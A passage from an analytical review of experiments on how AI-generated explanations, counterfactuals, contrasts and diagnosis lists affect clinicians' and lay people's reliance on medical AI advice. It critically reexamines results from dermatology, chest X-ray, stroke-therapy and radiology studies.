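Every display that increased the gain from right advice also increased the loss from wrong advice, as would be expected if people were deferring to the AI. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, they would do worse with written explanations than with no AI once its accuracy fell below about 61%. The displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but written explanations did significantly more harm than the basic display when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035).

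The overall gain also overstates the system's benefit. Accuracy on ordinary moles rose by 11.1 points. Half the images were of ordinary moles, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. Accuracy on melanomas matters more, because missing one is much worse than sending someone to a doctor about a harmless mole.

One of the paper's examples shows how the text misled people. The classifier labelled an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by pointing out that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too, and an untrained person cannot judge how much asymmetry is too much. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often applied a genuine criterion to a feature that was only partly present or hard to see.

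Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among the poorly rated explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be partly because a vague statement gives the reader little to compare with the image.

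GPT-4V also had no access to how the classifier reached its outputs, so its text could not explain the classifier's errors. Lack and colleagues make a related criticism, that the reasoning steps some language models display resemble an expert's deliberation but may not describe how the model reached its answer. They want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They base this proposal on other people's research and did not test it. Xu and colleagues' results for lay users give it some support, but the results for physicians were different.

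### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw an image with no patient history and typed their top three diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three choices was right 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. Wrong advice did not detectably change their accuracy under any of the four displays.

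Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form a belief. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, likewise describes expertise as a firewall. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because the physicians had few correct diagnoses to lose. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 images per physician, or about 380 in total. If the physicians would have got 11.5% of those right unaided, wrong advice could have overturned only about 44 correct diagnoses. Lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, which is more than physicians could have lost from a baseline of 11.5%. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician swaps her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's.

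The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but after seeing its answer, they ranked the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. One of their three choices was correct about 60% of the time, so many apparently listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. People who seldom move an AI's diagnosis to the top of their list will seldom be misled by it, even if they can't recognise its mistakes. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were similarly reluctant to switch.

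A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians is better evidence that experience matters. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Experience therefore seems to make people rely less on the AI, but the comparison does not show that it makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

The researchers selected images to reach the 79% figure. On the four diseases that made up most of the task, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives each disease equal weight, was 47.8%. The physicians' large gains therefore came from advice much better than the classifier would give on unselected images.

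Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the basic display, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Physicians' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with written explanations than without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08). But when lay people received wrong advice, written explanations made their confidence a worse guide.

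### When the AI's answer came first

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first protocol. Human-first participants answered alone and then again with the AI's advice. AI-first participants answered with the advice in view and then reconsidered with it hidden. After the second attempt, accuracy did not differ detectably between the protocols for either the public or the physicians.

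The case against AI-first in this study is based on the share of "deferential" participants, those whose only right answers were on images where the AI was also right. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average under AI-first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19.0 points higher. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and protocol, with only about 19 in each, so that difference amounts to three or four people.

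The definition of "deferential" is also a problem, because a physician who ignores the AI still counts as deferential if she misses the images it gets wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, she would miss both of two such images 78% of the time. A lay person with the average unaided accuracy of 69.7% would do so only 9% of the time, so the measure works better for the public. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5% among the public). Zewe and the paper interpret this as showing that those who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but weaker diagnosticians are more likely to be classed as deferential whatever advice they see, because they miss more images.

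The protocol changed an imperfect measure of deference and left final accuracy much the same, so the results only hint at a benefit from a human-first workflow, although Xu and colleagues call them clear evidence for it. Zewe also reports a suggestion, which the study did not test, that the system should ask for the user's own hypothesis and then point out other conditions to consider.

### Labels that survived the evidence

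In practice, doctors also see what happens to patients after they follow or reject advice, so they can find out that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give them an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

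The "high sensitivity" and "low sensitivity" labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, and their average ratings were 69.5 for high sensitivity and 51.0 for low sensitivity.

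The labels seemed right partly because they changed who got the drug, and therefore how many patients recovered in each group. An average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At the programmed rates, about 19 patients with the high label would recover and about 14 with the low label. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. In a real clinic, believing the label would mean about five fewer recoveries among the 30 "low sensitivity" patients.

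In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, of whom about 18 would have recovered, so most physicians had enough information to suspect that the drug was useless.

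This result is more worrying than the steady accuracy of Xu and colleagues' physicians, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to AI. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistake with a classification that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. People also tend to credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. They may simply have trusted the classification they were given.

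That trust was fairly reasonable at the start. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the system, and the physicians had no medical history or test results to check the label against. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial and that doctors normally learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. Still, the experiments show that feedback alone may not correct overreliance, because acting on a wrong label also determines which evidence people see.

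### Earlier experiments with chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared kinds of explanation on a task that the participants could do reasonably well. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person read 20 X-rays with no explanation of the AI's advice, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants decided whether it was present. The advice was right 70% of the time.

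Across all 80 X-rays, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but differences appeared when the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately. When the advice was wrong, people were 7.3 points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with text and a heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its advice came with a written explanation and 63.8% otherwise.

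Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, because it can describe a real shadow on the X-ray but attribute it to the wrong disease. Written explanations did the most harm in such cases. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate, people who saw text alone were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, text again increased agreement more than the other formats did, which helped people in this case.

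Poor heat maps, by contrast, made people more doubtful, which helped when the advice was wrong and hurt when it was right. Text and a heat map together did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the quality did not match, people did somewhat worse with heat maps than with no explanation. A clinician cannot know in advance whether a good explanation accompanies good advice.

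Participants nevertheless liked written explanations best and heat maps least. They estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made both equally accurate. A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors would probably pick the one that led to the most overreliance in this experiment. Participants also took longer with written explanations, about 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 for advice alone.

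Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would help clinicians recognize a badly flawed model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, along with advice from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one. Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps showed clinicians what the biased model was responding to, but few seem to have used them to reject its advice.

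*Do as AI say* (2021) tested how wrong advice affected physicians with different levels of expertise, comparing radiologists with physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians did not. Wrong advice still reduced accuracy in both groups, whatever its supposed source. The radiologists' scepticism about AI was therefore a poor guide to their behaviour, as were the physicians' attitudes in Vinas and colleagues' experiment.

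One-sided explanations can also increase the influence of advice when nobody checks whether the advice is right. Panigutti and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* that healthcare workers moved their estimates further towards the software's when its suggestion came with an explanation.

Some explanations have done better with specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that names the features dermatologists look for and outlines where each appears on the lesion. In a study with 116 clinicians, these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, but Xu and colleagues cite it as finding no significant difference in accuracy. A later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI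 enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a significant increase in balanced accuracy, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations as well. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues started at 73% accuracy and lost about 11 points to biased advice. Xu and colleagues' physicians started at 11.5% and lost almost nothing. Only the hospital clinicians had many right answers that bad advice could change, so these results don't show that primary care physicians resist it better. A fair test of resistance needs cases that clinicians usually get right on their own.

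Expertise probably helps, but only if it is expertise in the task. Xu and colleagues' physicians had practised for an average of six years, yet they could seldom identify these skin conditions from a photograph. Physicians in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment had practised for an average of 13 years, but that experience couldn't help them with an invented disease. An experienced dermatologist looking at a mole has much more relevant knowledge to help them recognise a wrong recommendation. Even so, *Do as AI say* found that wrong advice misled radiologists reading X-rays, so specialist knowledge doesn't fully protect against it.

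The AI's error rate also differed between experiments, from one image in six for Xu and colleagues' lay participants to three in ten for Kayser and colleagues. None of these experiments varied the error rate alone, so they cannot show whether frequent errors made people more cautious. Xu and colleagues cite related evidence from an earlier experiment by Groh and others, in which primary care physicians used one of two AI systems. The system with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin, while the one with 47% accuracy widened it. The wider gap suggests that bad advice influenced the physicians.

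The last difference is whether the reader can check anything in the explanation. A heat map centred on the edge of an X-ray is visibly odd, and a dermatologist can look at an outlined patch of a mole to see whether the named feature is there. The words "irregular border" give a lay person much less to check. But the opportunity to check is not enough. Most of the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study could see the recovery data and still followed the labels, and heat maps did not detectably protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from the biased model.

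Checking the facts in an explanation may not expose a wrong diagnosis either. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, written explanations did the most harm when they were relatively accurate and the diagnosis was wrong. A reader can confirm that a shadow cited as evidence of pneumonia is there, but the same shadow might fit heart failure just as well, and with a one-sided explanation she has to think of that alternative herself.

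## Experiments with counterfactuals, contrasts and lists of diagnoses

Several research groups have tested displays that recommend an answer and also show alternatives. Some show a counterfactual, some contrast the recommendation with another possible answer, and some list other diagnoses. Few of these experiments measured clinicians' decisions. The best-known counterfactual experiment included seven therapists, and the largest test of contrastive explanations included no clinicians.

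### Counterfactuals for stroke patients' movements

Therapists who treat stroke survivors have to judge how well a patient can move a weakened arm. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists with an average of about 13 years' experience and ten students with none to make this judgment. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, then scored the range of motion and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning backwards. A neural network scored the same movements using joint positions from a motion sensor.

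Everyone used two displays. One showed the AI's score and a chart comparing the patient's affected arm with the other arm on the three measurements that had influenced the score most. The other added written counterfactuals. For one patient whom the AI had scored 2 for range of motion, the text stated how far two joint measurements would have to fall for the score to become 0. Both displays used a human-first protocol.

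Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was right in only three of the eight that each person saw with each display. The counterfactuals reduced acceptance of wrong scores, but they also led people to reject more right ones:

| | Wrong scores accepted | Right scores rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer, out of 35 | 6 more, out of 21 |
| Students | 28 fewer, out of 50 | 4 more, out of 30 |

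The paper reports these changes as shares of all decisions, which makes them look smaller. Its headline result, a 21% reduction in overreliance, is really the net gain in decisions it counts as right (29 of 136).

The therapists' acceptance of wrong scores fell by 31 percentage points, and their acceptance of right scores fell by 29. They seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general, with little sign that they got better at spotting its errors. The students were more selective. Their acceptance of wrong scores fell by 56 points, and their acceptance of right scores fell by 13. If the same changes occurred with a more accurate AI, counterfactuals would help therapists only when the AI was right less than about 52% of the time, and students only when it was right less than about 81% of the time. Lee and Chew's model was right much more than 52% of the time on the full set of videos,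 so in ordinary use the therapists might have been better off without the counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals helped the students less on a second measure. Lee and Chew compared participants' scores with an expert therapist's and summarised the match as an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong, seeing its output lowered the students' F1 score by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. This 4-point difference is small given that the students rejected 28 more of the 50 wrong scores with counterfactuals. One possible reason is that Lee and Chew counted every rejection of a wrong score as a right decision, even though someone could reject a 2 that should be a 0 and settle on a 1. The therapists' F1 score fell by 8.6 points with the chart and 2.8 with counterfactuals.

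Therapists also took longer with counterfactuals, averaging 70 seconds per decision compared with 49 seconds with the chart alone. Participants found the counterfactual display less useful and more frustrating, and were less inclined to use it in practice, although they were evenly split on which display they preferred. Their average trust rating was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without. Lee and Chew see the lower rating as better calibrated because the AI was right only 37.5% of the time. But participants were rating their trust, not estimating the AI's accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether their trust would have risen with a more accurate AI.

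These results are too uncertain to guide clinical practice. The therapists' net gain in correct decisions was significant only at the 10% level, and all the videos came from 15 patients doing one exercise. The counterfactual display also included everything on the other display, so participants may have grown warier just because they had more text to read. A comparison with an equally long explanation of another kind would help to show whether the length or the content of the display had this effect.

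In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues studied four kinds of explanation for clinical decision support, including counterfactuals. They concluded that explanations in general can introduce overreliance, so it is risky to assume that counterfactuals protect against it.

### Scans altered to change the diagnosis

A counterfactual for a scan is a version of that scan altered just enough to change the classifier's output. A heat map shows which regions influenced the output but not what in those regions mattered. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue that this limitation is important in medicine because the relevant information in an image often lies in texture and structure. An altered X-ray could show a fainter shadow or a heart reduced to normal size.

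The changes in a counterfactual image have to be large enough for people to see. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), Cohen, Brooks and colleagues produced such changes with a second neural network that compresses an X-ray and rebuilds it. Adjusting the compressed version changes whole features rather than scattered pixels. The method turns the rebuilt images into a short looping video in which the features behind the classifier's diagnosis gradually disappear.

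*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) summarises a study in which two radiologists tested these videos. They looked at 240 X-rays in which a classifier had detected one of six findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Half of these detections were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three conventional heat maps and once with a counterfactual video, and rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. The video raised confidence by 0.15 points when the prediction was right (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points when it was wrong (p = 0.57).

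Only the first change is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the videos helped the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. That depends on the difference between the two changes, which is only 0.11 points on a five-point scale and could easily be due to chance, given how much the ratings varied. The radiologists also rated their confidence rather than making diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the videos would have prevented errors.

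The individual cases are more encouraging. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass in the chest. In the video the port shrank, so a radiologist could see what the classifier had responded to. For masses, radiologists' confidence rose by 0.25 points when the prediction was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tubes used to treat them. Counterfactual videos may be best at exposing errors like these, where the classifier responds to an object that any radiologist would recognise. They would help less when the classifier attributes a real shadow to the wrong disease.

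Altered images are useful only if clinicians can interpret them. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 26 medical students and 16 doctors saw a real X-ray and two altered versions of it, for example one with healthy lungs and one with fluid around the lungs. They had to pick the version that showed a named condition, and averaged 67.0% on a sliding scale where 50% meant no preference. In a separate task, they diagnosed AI-generated images less accurately and less confidently than real ones. The researchers intended the images for teaching, so participants received no recommendation to accept or reject.

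Other researchers have mostly asked whether counterfactual images look real. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), seven ophthalmologists tried to pick out the artificial image from sets of three retinal images. A later paper on retinal images, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, suggests using counterfactuals to train professionals and educate patients. Clinical tools need realistic images, but a realistic image can still encourage a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

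*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), which applies the idea to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, notes that an altered recording can change the classifier's output without corresponding to anything that happens in a real heart, and that a change that makes sense to a cardiologist may not alter the output. A designer who insists on plausible counterfactuals could therefore hide that the classifier is relying on something implausible, which a doctor would need to know. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) left for future work the question of whether clinicians find its images useful.

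### A common mistake as the foil

Buçinca and colleagues also compared contrastive explanations with one-sided ones in their exercise-recommendation experiment. US crowd workers, rather than clinicians, had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The one-sided explanation recommended pilates and gave every reason in its favour. The contrastive explanation added that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for her flexibility. It left out reasons that did not distinguish the two exercises.

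Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned display, then five more alone. The last five measured how much they had learned. After adjusting for scores on the first five, people who had seen contrasts with a predicted human answer averaged 47%, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had received no AI help. The 8-point difference between contrasts and one-sided explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it amounts to less than half a question out of five. People who had seen contrasts with their own first answer averaged 43%, which was not significantly higher than the average for one-sided explanations.

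The comparison with no AI is less reliable. According to the paper, the researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. This would tend to raise those groups' scores.

The learning did not detectably reduce accuracy. On the 14 questions with help, people were right 56% of the time with a predicted foil and 58% with a one-sided explanation, compared with 31% for people working alone. The AI was right 71% of the time, so on average people would have done better by accepting all its recommendations.

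Contrast did not reduce overreliance either. People accepted 58% of wrong recommendations with each display. But contrast had little chance to help, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, so participants could not be right by choosing either exercise on the screen. To produce an error, the researchers had the AI recommend the wrong answer people were most likely to choose and used the next most likely wrong answer as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing cases where the foil is better than the recommendation.

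The 58% also includes people who would have made the same common mistake without advice. Accuracy on the questions where the AI was wrong is a better measure of the harm. It was 14% for people with AI help and 29% for people without it.

If clinicians learned from contrasts as the crowd workers did, they might become less dependent on the software over time. However, the crowd workers began with little knowledge of the task and took the final test straight after practising. An experienced cardiologist has less to learn about common mistakes in diagnosing heart failure. Learning also varied with thinking style. After seeing predicted foils, crowd workers who scored high on an open-mindedness questionnaire averaged 52% on the final questions, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

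Treatment decisions may also be harder to reduce to a choice between a recommendation and one alternative. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians use an AI that recommended treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. An explanation of why one complete treatment is better than another might not address the part that a clinician doubted.

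### Radiologists and a list of five

The strongest apparent evidence against showing alternatives comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in free text.

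The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4. The plain output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential output listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The step-by-step output gave one diagnosis and a chain of reasoning for it, making it a one-sided explanation.

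| | No AI | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | – | 15 | 13 (first item), 16 (any item) | 16 |
| Accuracy compared with no AI, in points | – | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Adherence when GPT-4 was wrong | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Accuracy where GPT-4 was equally correct in every format | 77.6% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

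(For the list, adherence means giving the same diagnosis as the first item. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect justifications.)

Only step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy significantly compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. They suggest that the list of diagnoses narrowed the radiologists' thinking to those it named, as Fischhoff's fault trees did. Both explanations are plausible, but the data offer limited support for either.

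People who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw only a diagnosis, so there is no sign that the reasoning helped them spot errors. There is also no sign of the opposite effect, which Lack and colleagues worry about, that displayed reasoning makes a language model look like a superior authority and so encourages deference. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, which is too few to settle the matter.

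Differences in GPT-4's own accuracy could explain much of the result. If radiologists were right 90% of the time when GPT-4's first diagnosis was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, regardless of format, they would score 69% with the list, 75% with the plain diagnosis and 78% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning would then lead the list by 9 points and the plain diagnosis by 3. The actual leads were 9.7 and 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues regard the differences in GPT-4's accuracy as realistic because different prompts do produce answers of different quality. The experiment is therefore a reasonable comparison of three ways to use GPT-4, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how the advice is presented.

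The researchers tried to correct for this in one statistical model by adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two formats. But GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format, and the adjustment doesn't account for some wrong diagnoses being much easier to reject than others.

A simpler check used only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. In these cases, reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list, with accuracy of 94.0% for reasoning and 95.8% for the list. The percentages are consistent with only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all of them. This suggests that the list does no harm when its first diagnosis is right, but the check cannot show the list's effect when that diagnosis is wrong.

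Another analysis adjusted for how long the radiologists took, the length of their answers and the length of GPT-4's output. In that analysis, the result with the list was 4.8 points lower than with no AI. However, the format determines how much text the radiologists see and probably affects how long they take, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

Adherence to wrong advice was 63–80% with the list, more than double the rate with the other formats, which makes it harder to explain away. But the list gave wrong advice in only seven cases, compared with five for the plain diagnosis and four for step-by-step reasoning, and the three groups mostly saw different mistakes.

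Spitzer and colleagues did not record a first answer, so their data cannot distinguish radiologists who were misled by the list from those who would have given the same wrong answer without any help. In the paper's own example, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed masses behind the eye and in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The step-by-step output diagnosed this correctly, but the list put "metastatic carcinoma", a different kind of spreading cancer, first. That answer is wrong but close, and some radiologists might have given it without AI. Knowing how often the group without AI gave the same wrong answers would help to separate the two explanations.

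Clinicians who reject a wrong diagnosis still have to find the right one. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but they often replaced them with other wrong ones. This follows from their overall accuracy, which was below GPT-4's 80% (16 of 20 cases). They followed at least 90.8% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, so they got at least 14.5 of those 16 cases right on average. They therefore got fewer than 1.5 of the other four right, or less than about 37%.

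The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have used their ratings to choose one. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which was already old when the radiologists took part in November 2025, so a hospital would be using a different AI by now. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may work better with more accurate models, which fits the eight-case comparison.

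### What a list leaves out

A bare list of diagnoses shows the doctor what else might be wrong with the patient but does not contrast the possibilities. For the breathless man, the list "pneumonia, heart failure, bronchitis" would remind a doctor to consider heart failure but would not help her choose between it and pneumonia.

GPT-4's lists also included reasons. In the eye example, the list described lymphoma as less likely than carcinoma because lymphoma would not usually spread so widely to the liver and spine. It included similar reasons against the other three alternatives, and so contrasted the first choice with four foils.

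The right diagnosis, melanoma, was not on the list, and the reasons given there could not have ruled it out. Melanoma also spreads to the liver, so the liver masses did not favour carcinoma over melanoma. The useful clue was the long-standing blindness in the affected eye, which suggested that the cancer had begun there. The step-by-step output cited the blindness in support of melanoma but did not compare melanoma with any other diagnosis. A radiologist considering melanoma would have found no reason in the list to prefer carcinoma to it.

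Spitzer and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about contrastive explanations. A better test would keep GPT-4's diagnosis the same in every group and change only the explanation. One group would see reasons for that diagnosis, while another would see reasons to prefer it to the answer they had just given. The test would need enough wrong diagnoses to show whether the contrast helped people reject errors or led them to abandon right answers.

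*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) further analyses a smaller trial in Japan that shows the effect of lists alone more clearly. In the trial, 22 physicians each read 16 written cases. Half the physicians also saw a list of diagnoses that an AI had generated from information the patient had entered before the appointment. The list included the right diagnosis in eight of the cases. Both groups read the same cases, so the results of the group without the list show how hard those cases were.

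*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* found almost no overall difference in accuracy, 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it. When the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who didn't. When the right diagnosis was missing, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%. The fault-tree research would predict this lower accuracy when the diagnosis is missing, but neither the increase nor the decrease was statistically significant, and each is based on only 88 decisions per group.

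If those estimates are roughly right, a list helps overall when it includes the right diagnosis in more than about 41% of cases. GPT-4's lists for the radiologists included it in 80%, so by that reasoning they should have helped more than they did. The comparison is loose because the physicians in the Japanese trial read different cases with a different AI. Still, it suggests that the order of the diagnoses and the reasons given for them may matter, as well as whether the right one is on the list.

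The length of a list may matter too. GPT-4 never ranked the right diagnosis below second place, so the last three items in its lists gave the radiologists more to read without helping them find it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which showing an AI's top two predictions reduced overreliance in some situations. A list of two would also leave more room to compare the diagnoses. In three of the radiology cases, GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis second, and a radiologist needed a reason to prefer it to the first. The adherence figures combine these cases with the four in which the right diagnosis was missing, so they do not show how often the radiologists found the right diagnosis when it was ranked second.

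## Experiments in which the AI argues both sides

GPT-4's lists of diagnoses included arguments for the first item and against the others. In Judicial AI, a protocol from a research group at the University of Milano-Bicocca, the software instead presents arguments for each of two opposing answers and recommends neither. The idea comes from the courtroom, where a judge hears both sides before deciding. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tried it with surgeons and radiologists looking for fractures in spinal X-rays.

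### Two maps for one X-ray

Judicial AI is a human-first protocol, with three steps for each X-ray:

1. The clinician studies the image alone, records "fracture" or "no fracture", and rates her confidence.
2. The software shows her two heat maps, known as activation maps, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture.
3. She keeps or changes her diagnosis and rates her confidence again.

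An image classifier can produce a map for either answer, including the one it gives a lower probability. In a hypothetical example, the map for "fracture" might highlight a vertebra that looks slightly flattened at the front, while the one for "no fracture" might highlight the same vertebra's unbroken outline. The clinician has to decide which feature matters more, without a recommendation from the software.

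Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?*, calls such explanations "perorative", meaning that they argue persuasively for one answer and are not necessarily factual, unlike the weighed evidence in Miller's Evaluative AI.

Judicial AI argues both sides, so every case includes an argument for a wrong answer. A conventional system that is right 80% of the time argues for a wrong answer in only one case in five, although in those cases it offers no argument for the right one. Fregosi reports that in her group's earlier research, misleading explanations made decisions worse even when the AI's recommendation was right. In *A Frictional Design Approach*, Fregosi and Cabitza accept that a convincing argument for the wrong answer could still bias users of a Judicial system, but they expect the opposing argument to limit the damage.

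The researchers accept this risk because they worry about the effects of leaving all the interpreting to software. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) use the term "frictional AI" for decision support that deliberately leaves the user some mental work, in the hope of reducing overreliance and loss of skill while keeping the benefits of assistance. Judicial AI is one example, and cognitive forcing follows similar reasoning. They concede that the link between ready-made answers and loss of skill still needs strong evidence, but argue that designers should assume it exists until someone shows otherwise.

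Maps that support both answers are also harder to design than one might expect. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of producing them for vertebral fractures, and a generative method gave the maps that overlapped most with clinicians' own assessments. These maps may be easier for clinicians to follow, but the overlap does not show that they improve decisions. If a clinician has focused on the wrong vertebra, a map that highlights the same one will not help her notice the mistake.

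### What happened to accuracy and confidence

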